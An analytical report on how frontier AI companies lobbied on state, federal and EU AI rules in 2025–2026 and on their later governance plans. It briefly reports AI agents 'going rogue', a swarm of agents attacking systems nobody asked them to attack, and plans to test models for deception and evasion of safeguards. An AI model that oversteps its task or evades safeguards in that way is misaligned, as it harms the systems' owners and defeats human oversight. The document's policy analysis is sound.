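On August 11, OpenAI proposed a different way to comply. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. Either would have been enough. The EU code contains detailed safety commitments, but a federal agreement could be a voluntary arrangement to let officials test a model, and a company with only that agreement might not have had to publish anything. Lehane did not forecast AGI or describe any particular danger from AI in the letter.

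Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. Amodei said the bill could go further, but that SB 1047's precise tests might have gone out of date quickly. He also said Anthropic already did the kind of testing and disclosure the bill required, so supporting it required little change, though a law would make it harder for the company to stop those practices.

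The final bill also gave companies 15 days to report most incidents, as Anthropic had sought in 2024. Anthropic accepted broader whistleblower protections than it had wanted then. SB 53 protected employees who reported a specific and substantial danger even if their company had broken no rule, but it covered only staff responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents.

Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September. OpenAI, which had not endorsed the bill, said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Fortune, 2025). Meta called the law "a positive step". Trade groups representing some of these companies had urged Newsom to veto it, according to Tech Policy Press. TechNet, whose members included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, was among the groups that had opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.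 Its advice to officials conflicted with Anthropic's, even though Anthropic helped fund the group.

### New York, Illinois and Brussels

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which required developers of powerful models to test their safety and assess their risks. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, concentrated their lobbying in the state on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and academic institutions that includes Meta and IBM, ran advertisements against the act, according to *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*.

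On December 11, Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, according to Alston & Bird's *New York Regulates Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026). She had first agreed with legislators to amend it to match California's SB 53 more closely. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that some safety advocates said the changes considerably weakened it. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The act already resembled SB 53 by then, so their statements are not evidence that either company supported the earlier, stronger version.

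Better evidence comes from Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favor of SB 315, according to WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The bill required large frontier developers to hire independent auditors, a requirement that California's legislators had dropped. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, told legislators that three leading companies had found in their own evaluations that their models could provide meaningful help in building a biological weapon. The House passed the bill 110–0, according to the radio station Rewind 93.5, and the governor signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

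This was a real change for OpenAI. In March 2025 it had proposed a purely voluntary federal scheme, and a year or so later it supported a state law that would make it pay outsiders to check its work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI called its approach "reverse federalism", in which states would pass nearly identical laws that together would serve as a national standard. After the Senate's 99–1 vote, this may have been the quickest way for OpenAI to get uniform rules.

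In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply with the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing is weaker evidence of a company's attitude to regulation than support for a new law would be, because the Act's duties applied whether or not a company signed.

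The table shows each company's position on all five measures. A dash means that the company had no widely reported position of its own.

| Company | Federal ban on state laws | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requested preemption; Lehane backed it publicly | Did not endorse; requested other ways to comply | Supported near signing | Supported | Signed |
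| Anthropic | Opposed | Supported | Supported near signing | Supported | Signed |
| Google | Requested preemption; reportedly lobbied for the ban | – (TechNet opposed unless amended) | Lobbied; position not reported | – | Signed |
| Meta | Requested preemption; reportedly lobbied and funded a group that advertised for the ban | Did not endorse; praised it once signed | Lobbied; belonged to a group that advertised against it | – | Refused |
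| Microsoft | Reportedly lobbied for the ban | – | – | – | Signed |

### The case for one federal standard

Companies that wanted preemption argued that it would make regulation more effective as well as cheaper. Lehane made this argument most persuasively in his letter to Newsom. Some tests of dangerous capabilities require secret information and national security expertise, which federal agencies have and states lack. A state official probably cannot judge whether a model gives useful advice about a pathogen if the facts are classified. When it published the letter, OpenAI (2025) added that legislators were considering about 1,000 state bills, and that a patchwork of rules could slow innovation without improving safety. Companies might then spend money on paperwork that they could have spent on tests. Lehane also expected Chinese developers to ignore state laws and benefit from the burden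 on their American rivals.

The point about classified testing is sound, but it does not require preemption, because a state can make a company publish its safety plan while a federal agency tests the model. Obsolete also found little evidence that state laws conflict. When its author asked supporters of the ban for laws that required contradictory actions, one replied that state legislation used 57 different definitions of AI. That many definitions would create more work for a company's lawyers, but a company can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest.

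MultiState found that the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models had nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, apart from the Illinois audits. The companies' worry about a patchwork of state laws was more reasonable for the hundreds of bills on other subjects, such as hiring and deepfakes.

A demanding federal law could have protected people better than three state laws, since it would have covered everyone and drawn on better expertise, but Congress was not offering one in 2025. The House bill would have removed state duties without replacing them, and OpenAI's March proposal was voluntary. Amodei's version of the argument is stronger because he made preemption conditional on a federal duty.

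### What OpenAI and Anthropic published in the same months

In November 2025, between California's law and New York's, OpenAI published "AI progress and recommendations". The company expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 or later. It called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic, wrote that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to control them, and said the whole field might need to slow down. OpenAI was much franker about danger here than in Lehane's submission to the White House or Altman's Senate testimony earlier that year.

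OpenAI was less forthcoming about law. It said that if AI develops like earlier technologies, most developers and nearly all uses of existing systems should face few new burdens and no patchwork of state rules. If superintelligence arrives at unprecedented speed, it said, ordinary regulation probably won't achieve much, and companies should work closely with governments and their safety institutes. The second point may be true, but the combination is convenient for OpenAI because it gives officials a reason to regulate lightly if AI is ordinary and a reason not to rely on regulation if it is extraordinary. OpenAI did not say what law would stop a company from deploying a superintelligence it could not control.

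In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. He discussed at length biological weapons, dictatorship, job losses and AI systems acting against their developers. Fortune (2026) observed that he repeated earlier concerns, sometimes in starker language and with shorter timelines. It also noted that Anthropic's focus on safety had helped it win business from large companies, because safety work also made its models more reliable. Frightening essays about AI may therefore hurt Anthropic less than they would hurt a company with a different reputation.

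The essay was more cautious about remedies than about dangers. As Lawfare noted, Amodei criticized what he saw as sensationalism in the debates of 2023 and 2024. He also criticized the turn toward celebrating AI's benefits from 2025. He wanted lawmakers to begin with transparency and add narrower, stronger rules as evidence accumulated, and Anthropic's support for all three state laws was consistent with that advice. But the advice did not fit the forecast. If powerful AI might arrive in a year or two, lawmakers who begin by making companies publish their plans have little time to collect evidence, draft a stronger law and pass it.

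In April 2026, OpenAI published a paper on industrial policy that treated the transition to superintelligence as already under way. It proposed a public wealth fund to give citizens a share of AI's gains, trials of a shorter working week, and taxes that depend less on wages. None of these would obviously benefit an AI company, and they assume that AI will soon change the economy profoundly. OpenAI also suggested audits for a small number of the most capable models and supported the Illinois audit law that spring, so its paper was consistent with what it told legislators, at least on audits.

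### Lobbying budgets and super PACs

American companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. OpenAI's reported spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. Meta, a much older and larger company, reported more than $24 million for 2024. The disclosures list the subjects and bills that lobbyists discussed but not which side they took, so a larger budget does not by itself show opposition to regulation.

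Election donations soon far exceeded these sums. Leading the Future, a super PAC founded in August 2025, backs candidates who favor rapid AI development and lighter regulation. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts to support or oppose candidates, as long as it does not coordinate with them. Leading the Future reported raising $50.3 million in 2025, according to the news site NOTUS. Nearly all of it came from four individuals who gave $12.5 million each: OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Leading the Future also named the firm and the AI company Perplexity among its donors.

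The largest donor on the other side was Anthropic. In February 2026, it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to super PACs that support AI regulation (WYSU, 2026). By August, Anthropic had given $40 million and Amodei had given $1 million (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). The nonprofit said in June that it had raised $80 million. These figures suggest that Anthropic supplied about half of the nonprofit's money, although an article in Futurism described the company as its sole backer.

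| Donor | Source of the money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman and his wife | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million in 2025 |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action | $40 million by August 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Personal | Public First Action | $1 million in May 2026 |
| Meta | Company | American Technology Excellence Project, its own super PAC | Planned to spend $65 million on state races |

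Published fundraising totals for Leading the Future vary. WYSU reported more than $75 million by June 2026, while Futurism, citing the Financial Times, reported more than $125 million. The higher figure may include pledges or affiliated groups. Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms* cites a Washington Post total of more than $185 million for all major AI donors. These figures are for money raised or committed, and the groups had spent much less.

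### The race against the author of the RAISE Act

The 2026 primaries drew $50.7 million from the two rival networks, Leading the Future's and Public First's, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarized Sledge's count for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). About 42 percent of that, $21.3 million, was spent for or against one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act as a New York State Assembly member and who lost in June 2026. Public First's side spent $13 million supporting him, which implies that Leading the Future spent roughly $8 million opposing him.

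OpenAI had expressed support for the RAISE Act six months earlier. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife supplied about half of what Leading the Future raised in 2025, and the super PAC then tried to end the career of the legislator who wrote the act. Brockman's donation was personal and did not state OpenAI's policy, but a state legislator considering a similar bill would have reason to pay more attention to the $8 million than to OpenAI's statement of support. Anthropic's political funding was consistent with its public position. Public First Action, which it funded, said it supported state legislatures and opposed federal efforts to freeze their work "without adequate federal safeguards", which was close to what Amodei had written about the ten-year ban.

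Josh Vlasto, one of the leaders of Leading the Future, also called for urgency. He told CNBC that it was important to settle the rules for AI "now and urgently" because people were adopting the technology so quickly. The group wanted rules that its donors would find acceptable. CNBC also reported that 25 of the 28 candidates the group had backed won their primaries, and that all of Public First Action's candidates had won except Bores. These records are weak evidence of influence, since a super PAC can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway.

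By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, bringing the known total for the two networks to at least $58 million. Only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Sledge reported that the groups were changing tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash. He also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules.

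In November, the AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it was not a neutral observer and had its own Republican super PAC. Voters also had many reasons besides AI to reject a Republican in 2026.

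## June to August 2026: company heads publish plans for binding rules

Between June 10 and July 14, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for governing frontier models. In March 2025, none of the three companies had asked the White House to require model testing unconditionally. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), all three leaders now wanted outsiders to examine the most capable models before release. Their plans differ more than that account implies, especially on whether anyone could stop a company from releasing a model.

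### Claude Mythos Preview and the software flaws

The plans followed a jump in AI's ability to find security flaws in software. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, discovered thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities in 2026, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker break into a system or take control of it. Someone who finds one can report it to the software's maker for repair or use it in an attack, so such a model can help both defenders and attackers. Which group benefits more depends largely on who gets the model first and how quickly software owners install the repairs.

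Earlier warnings, such as Amodei's 2023 timetable for biological weapons, were extrapolations that officials had to take on trust. A software flaw is easier to check because the software's maker can reproduce it. Even officials who don't believe in AGI can see why a tool that finds security flaws in every major operating system matters to banks and power companies.

The Trump administration had left AI largely unregulated before what Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) called "the Mythos scare". In early June, the president signed an executive order on voluntary government review of models before release. Later that month, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI agreed to offer its next models, GPT-5.6, first to government-approved partners.

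In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay with the same title as the company's summary, Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview proved "beyond doubt" that AI models had become tools of national strategic consequence. That is a reasonable reading for cyberattacks. He then wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might come soon after. Those are still forecasts, and flaws in web browsers are only indirect evidence for them.

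### Anthropic's plan: the power to block

Amodei thought powerful AI was likely if existing trends held for "only a year or two longer", and he used that forecast to argue for a binding rule. He compared frontier models to airplanes and wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Qualified outsiders would have to test the models, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that posed unacceptable risks.

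The details are in a legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay. It would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047 and SB 53. The developer would also need more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research, so a small company with one large model would be exempt. A covered developer would have to do the following:

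1. Test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.
2. Publish a safety framework, a report on each significantly more capable model it releases, and an overall risk report at least every six months.
3. Within six months of the law's enactment, start engaging an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted reports, examine the company's best models and publish a separate judgement of the risks.
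4. Report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days.

Some of this goes beyond what Anthropic had accepted before. The framework would require companies to report any theft of a model's weights, while SB 53 requires a report only if someone is hurt. It would also protect whistleblowers more broadly than Anthropic had wanted in 2024. Companies would have to give staff anonymous internal channels to report any serious risk to public safety, and could not retaliate against people who reported to the government in good faith.

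Axios described Amodei's plan as an agency that could block a release "immediately, from Day 1", but Anthropic's framework lists the power to block among "possible approaches" and adds that policymakers could begin with something lighter. Under the approach it sets out, an agency could act if a company had skipped a required report, if its evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe from a model in use. The agency could then fine the company, stop it from releasing further covered models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already on the market. Anthropic also suggested optional limits on the agency, such as making it go to court for each remedy or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of risk.

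The framework lets a developer release a model without waiting for the evaluator. The evaluator reviews the company's most recent risk report, which could be nearly six months old, and the company could release a much stronger model in the meantime. The FAA, by contrast, certifies an aircraft design before airlines carry passengers in it. Congress could write an FAA-style law based on Amodei's essay, but copying the framework's text might produce one that mostly applies after release.

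Anthropic wanted fines that rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue, though it gave no percentage. States would keep their laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as "the strongest measures" in the framework, and even then Congress could override only state rules on the same functions, such as testing for catastrophic risk. This partly makes up for the vagueness about blocking. Congress could start with a lighter law, but under Anthropic's proposal that law could not override those of California, New York or Illinois.

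### OpenAI's plan: a mandatory test that cannot stop a release

OpenAI had published its own blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), eight days before Amodei's essay. The blueprint is dated June 2, and the company announced it the next day in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). The company wrote that the world needed "more than voluntary commitments", reversing its position of March 2025. Its main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI saw early signs of this and thought it might become the defining problem of frontier safety in the coming decade.

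The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's successor to the AI Safety Institute, would do the testing. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the law would make developers submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would examine what each model could do and how well its safeguards worked, and could recommend changes, but its role was "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to deploy the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it was short of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

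Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a line-by-line markup of the blueprint, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan (2026) wrote that at this point in the blueprint "mandatory" quietly becomes closer to "advisory".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Congress gives CAISI 45 days to test a model. On day 30, CAISI finds that the model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. The company could publish the finding, reply that its filters are adequate, and legally release the model on day 46. If five companies submit models in the same month and CAISI has the staff to test only three, the other two could legally release theirs untested. As Khan pointed out, the rule is weakest when the agency is busiest. A different default would avoid this, and she suggested giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late.

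OpenAI's proposal would be binding, since a developer that refused to submit its model for government testing would break the law. But the government could not block a model, so the proposal is still a transparency law, with the addition of government testing. That is consistent with Altman's opposition to prior approval in 2025 and weaker than the licensing requirement he asked for in 2023.

The blueprint would put some pressure on companies. It would preserve their liability for severe harms, and a written government warning that a company ignored would be damaging evidence in court. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had never had a recognized safety evaluation, so a company that avoided evaluation could lose government customers. Khan also accepted the argument that the design prevents any single government censor from blocking a company's release. She thought the combination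 would work for most dangers but not for the worst ones, such as a pandemic, because a lawsuit cannot undo them.

Other parts of the blueprint depend on things that do not exist yet. OpenAI never defined "severe risk" or set a threshold for which models count as the most capable. It wanted "enforceable consequences" for companies that broke the rules but did not specify any fines. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop one with the companies whose progress it would measure. Khan feared that whoever shapes such a measure would in effect decide what counts as dangerous. She also asked why the blueprint relies on a new industry of private assessors when there are only about five frontier developers, few enough for government staff to assess directly.

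OpenAI wanted Congress to override state laws covering the same frontier risks as the federal framework once that framework was "in place". Khan warned that Congress might override state laws before the federal tests worked. OpenAI's condition would prevent this only if "in place" means working, not just enacted, and the framework could take years to work after it was enacted. For example, a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

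In July, Lehane presented the state laws as steps toward a national standard (*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, 2026). In September, Lehane went further and wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). OpenAI had not endorsed that bill in 2025.

### Altman's international forum and the G7 summit

In his own Financial Times article of July 1, Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would set standards and give impartial analysis of what AI can do and how dangerous it is. The forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). He wrote that it could also govern the laboratories and protect them from commercial pressure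 to race unsafely. He insisted that elected representatives, not "a small number of companies in San Francisco", must make the most important decisions (quoted in Reece, 2026).

He based his proposal partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, as OpenAI had in 2023, but the penalty was now loss of access to the technology. That would matter a great deal to a country without a frontier developer, but much less to OpenAI, which cannot lose access to its own models. SiliconANGLE added that inspectors can visit an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but outsiders can see little of how companies train models inside data centers.

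Altman had raised the forum at the G7 summit in France in June, where executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed common standards with world leaders. The three companies favored common standards but disagreed about the institution. Altman wanted an international forum that would act as a check on the companies. Amodei, in an essay published shortly before, wanted each national government to regulate its own companies while a coalition of democracies coordinated the rules, shared chips and denied them to adversaries. Every member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition would mainly put pressure on rival states and leave national agencies to restrain developers.

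Brookings analysts argued that the G7 should accept the companies' offer only after changing it so that governments could enforce it. They cited the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. The task force cannot fine a country, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks treat those countries as risky. Altman was relying on roughly the same idea, that a standard can have force without being law if the consequences of ignoring it are serious enough.

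### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis published his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on July 14. Of the three plans, his differed most from what his company had said before. In its March 2025 submission, Google had barely mentioned AGI and had complained that risk got too much attention. Hassabis wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away" and might have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He called for urgent action on the risks. He signed as head of Google DeepMind but published on his own Substack page, so his plan is less clearly a statement of Google's policy than the 2025 submission was.

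His template was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. The industry funds it, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI version would set threshold scores on a series of benchmarks, and any model that reached them would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from and whether or not anyone could download it. Benchmark scores track capability more closely than the number of operations used in training, but no one can know whether the rules apply to a model until it has been tested.

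At first, companies would voluntarily hand over models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. This would be the clearest power to block a model in any of the plans. Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when. He told Axios he wanted the body running before the end of the year, but that date was for the voluntary stage. He also wrote that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the situation became serious enough.

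Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk all praised the proposal. So did David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposed anything resembling a licence. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Some supporters may therefore have liked it because it would limit the government's role. Critics also worried about regulatory capture, since startups would find certification much harder than the three largest laboratories would.

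| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint | Altman's article | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^25 training operations, from developers with large AI revenue or research spending | The "most capable" models; no threshold | Frontier models; no threshold reported | Models that reach benchmark scores set by the body |
| Who tests | The developer, then an independent evaluator; perhaps a government agency later | CAISI, with outside auditors and assessors | The forum would analyze capabilities and risks | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
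| Power to block a release | Proposed, but with several designs and a lighter start allowed | None | None reported | None at first; later, models must pass to enter the US market |
| State laws | Stay in force unless a federal law is at least as strong | Overridden on the same frontier risks | No proposal reported | Not mentioned |
| Penalties | Fines that rise with global revenue and repeated violations | "Enforceable consequences", unspecified; liability for severe harms | Loss of access to the technology | No fines; later, exclusion from the US market |

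On July 28, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued instead that putting "personal superintelligence" in everyone's hands would protect people from a future run by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The same day, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI labs asked the US government to help create international tools for slowing AI down if it began to advance beyond human control.

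Altman was on Capitol Hill the next day, soon after two of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he supported legislation to slow AI development. Axios described a more limited position, in which the government would build the means to slow AI so that it could use them later if it chose to.

### The draft bill in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in the first week of June, a version released for comment before a bill is formally introduced. Like the Anthropic and OpenAI plans, the draft included a duty to report incidents. Khan thought the various proposals agreed most widely on this point.

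The draft proposed weaker enforcement than the framework Anthropic published about a week later. Anthropic said that the power to block or deter a dangerous release went beyond existing proposals in Congress. On that point, the draft was closer to OpenAI's blueprint than to Amodei's plan or the later stage of Hassabis's plan.

Khan estimated that the draft implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Anthropic's size test covers any developer that spends at least ten times that, $1 billion a year, on research, and CAISI would have to examine several such developers. She thought hiring would be a bigger problem than computing, because testing a model costs far less than training one, while people who can do the testing can earn much more at the companies. If Congress combined this budget with OpenAI's rule on missed deadlines, companies could release many models before CAISI had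 finished examining them.

### Why Anthropic had asked for less

In his essay, Amodei said that Anthropic and other safety advocates had for several years concentrated on transparency laws, chip export controls and data about jobs. "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible," he wrote, because most policymakers judged AI by what it could do at the time and saw something like a new consumer app.

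His second reason was that strict rules written early might have missed the real dangers. He had learned from Anthropic's voluntary safety policy that when a company fixes its requirements in advance, the least important ones can easily take up 95 percent of the work, while some of the largest risks turn out not to be covered. A legislature takes much longer to amend a law than a company takes to rewrite its own policy.

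This is an admission that Anthropic asked for less regulation than it believed was necessary, which is part of what the deflation critique alleges. Amodei attributes the gap to politics and uncertainty, not to the cost of regulation. The record supports one of these reasons better than the other.

Political feasibility explains well why Anthropic proposed a conditional testing duty in March 2025, when the White House wanted fewer regulatory burdens, but it doesn't explain why Amodei never asked Newsom to sign SB 1047, a strong bill that needed only the governor's signature. Only the worry about badly aimed rules can excuse that, and Amodei's essay cites the SB 1047 letters as an example of it.

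Uncertainty does not fully explain why Anthropic wanted looser rules in 2024, because Amodei had asked the Senate in July 2023, when the dangers were less clear, to bar the release of any model that failed its tests. In March 2024, Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) called for effective testing of frontier systems by outsiders. Anthropic told California that such rules are hard to write, and it may have learned this in the meantime. But a company worried about its costs would have acted in much the same way, asking for strict rules when no bill existed and looser ones when a bill was close to passing.

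The events of 2026 count in Amodei's favor. Anthropic supported audits in Illinois, then asked for federal rules with heavier duties when he thought policymakers were unusually open to them. If cost had been the main concern, its requests should have become weaker as regulation became more likely. Anthropic also published its framework before the Commerce Department ordered its products off the market, so that order can't have been what made it want predictable rules.

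Feasibility also explains why a company would make a modest request better than it explains why the company wouldn't say the request is modest. A company can ask for the law it thinks it can get and say in the same letter that the law will not be enough. Amodei did some of this in 2025, when he said SB 53 could go further. Officials who read "not enough" in June 2026 had more reason to worry than those who had heard only that a transparency law was a good idea.

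Some evidence could separate his explanation from commercial caution:

- **Internal memos from 2024 and 2025.** If Anthropic's policy staff mostly estimated what legislators would accept and which tests would work, that would support him. If they mostly estimated compliance costs and losses to competitors, it would not.
- **Requests made in private.** Legislators know whether Anthropic's lobbyists welcomed or resisted stronger testing duties that had a real chance of passing.
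- **A rule that would hurt Anthropic more than its rivals.** Support for such a rule would be costly, so it would be hard to explain as commercial caution.

Congress would create a further test if it took up a bill requiring developers to get an evaluator's approval before release. Anthropic's framework leaves open whether to require this, and the company's lobbyists would have to say whether they wanted it.

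## September to December 2026: calls for a slower pace and a voluntary accord

From September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI argued that companies should limit how fast or how far AI improves. President Trump opposed a federal law on AI safety, and Congress was not close to passing one. In the same months, the two companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House and another in Paris.

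### Amodei asks the industry to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on September 12, Amodei wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

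In March 2025, Anthropic had used its forecast of powerful AI to ask the White House for 50 gigawatts of electricity. Amodei was now using a claim about fast progress to ask for restraint. An official who believed that claim would also have a reason to regulate AI.

He did not propose to halt training. Pacing, as he defined it, means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm this. His plan had three steps:

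1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps assess the training process as well as finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
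3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The other steps depend on the evaluators, because a company that slows down needs to know whether its rivals are slowing down too. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, who have a regulator's legal powers, METR works at Anthropic with the company's permission.

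Companies cannot take the second step entirely on their own, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. The third step depends on governments. In October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had refused such cooperation. However, the White House had also taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei later praised.

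Amodei wrote that he had not called for a slowdown earlier because the idea "made little sense" in 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in significant ways. Studying them to learn how to align powerful AI, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research on the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk.

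This is in tension with his Senate testimony of July 2023, when he said that rigorous standards might substantially slow the industry and that this might be necessary. Both statements can be sincere. In 2023 he was prepared to accept a slowdown as a side effect of mandatory tests, and in 2026 he wanted one for the research time it would provide. Still, a senator would not have guessed from the testimony that he thought slowing down made little sense.

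### Five principles for a law

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned part of the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles. The first three would require companies to assess risks, submit their models to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The fourth would set speed limits to keep recursive self-improvement from running its full course, and the fifth would pace frontier development as a whole. Anthropic's June framework had already included risk reports, tests and independent evaluators. The last two principles went further, because a legal limit on speed could restrain a company even if its models had passed every test.

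He still called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build it first, and he believed companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

He also announced steps Anthropic would take without waiting for a law. The company delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

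| Proposal | What Anthropic was doing by choice | What it could not do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Had begun working with them | Make other companies accept them, which would take a law |
| Risk assessment, testing and auditing | Publishing risk reports and testing its own models | Create a federal duty for every frontier developer |
| Speed limits on recursive self-improvement | Waiting 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Limit how rivals use their models, which would take an agreement or a law |
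| Pacing the frontier | Delaying one training run and pausing general releases | Slow the industry, which would take other companies and probably government support |
| Coordination with authoritarian states | Advocating it | Negotiate or verify an agreement between governments |

Amodei's announcement did not make any of the measures in the middle column legally binding. He called them voluntary and hoped to formalize them over time. California's SB 53 offers one way to do that because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If Anthropic wrote embedded evaluators into its framework and then excluded them, the state could in principle fine it up to $1 million. Anthropic could avoid the fine by revising the framework first.

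### OpenAI proposes a limit relative to people

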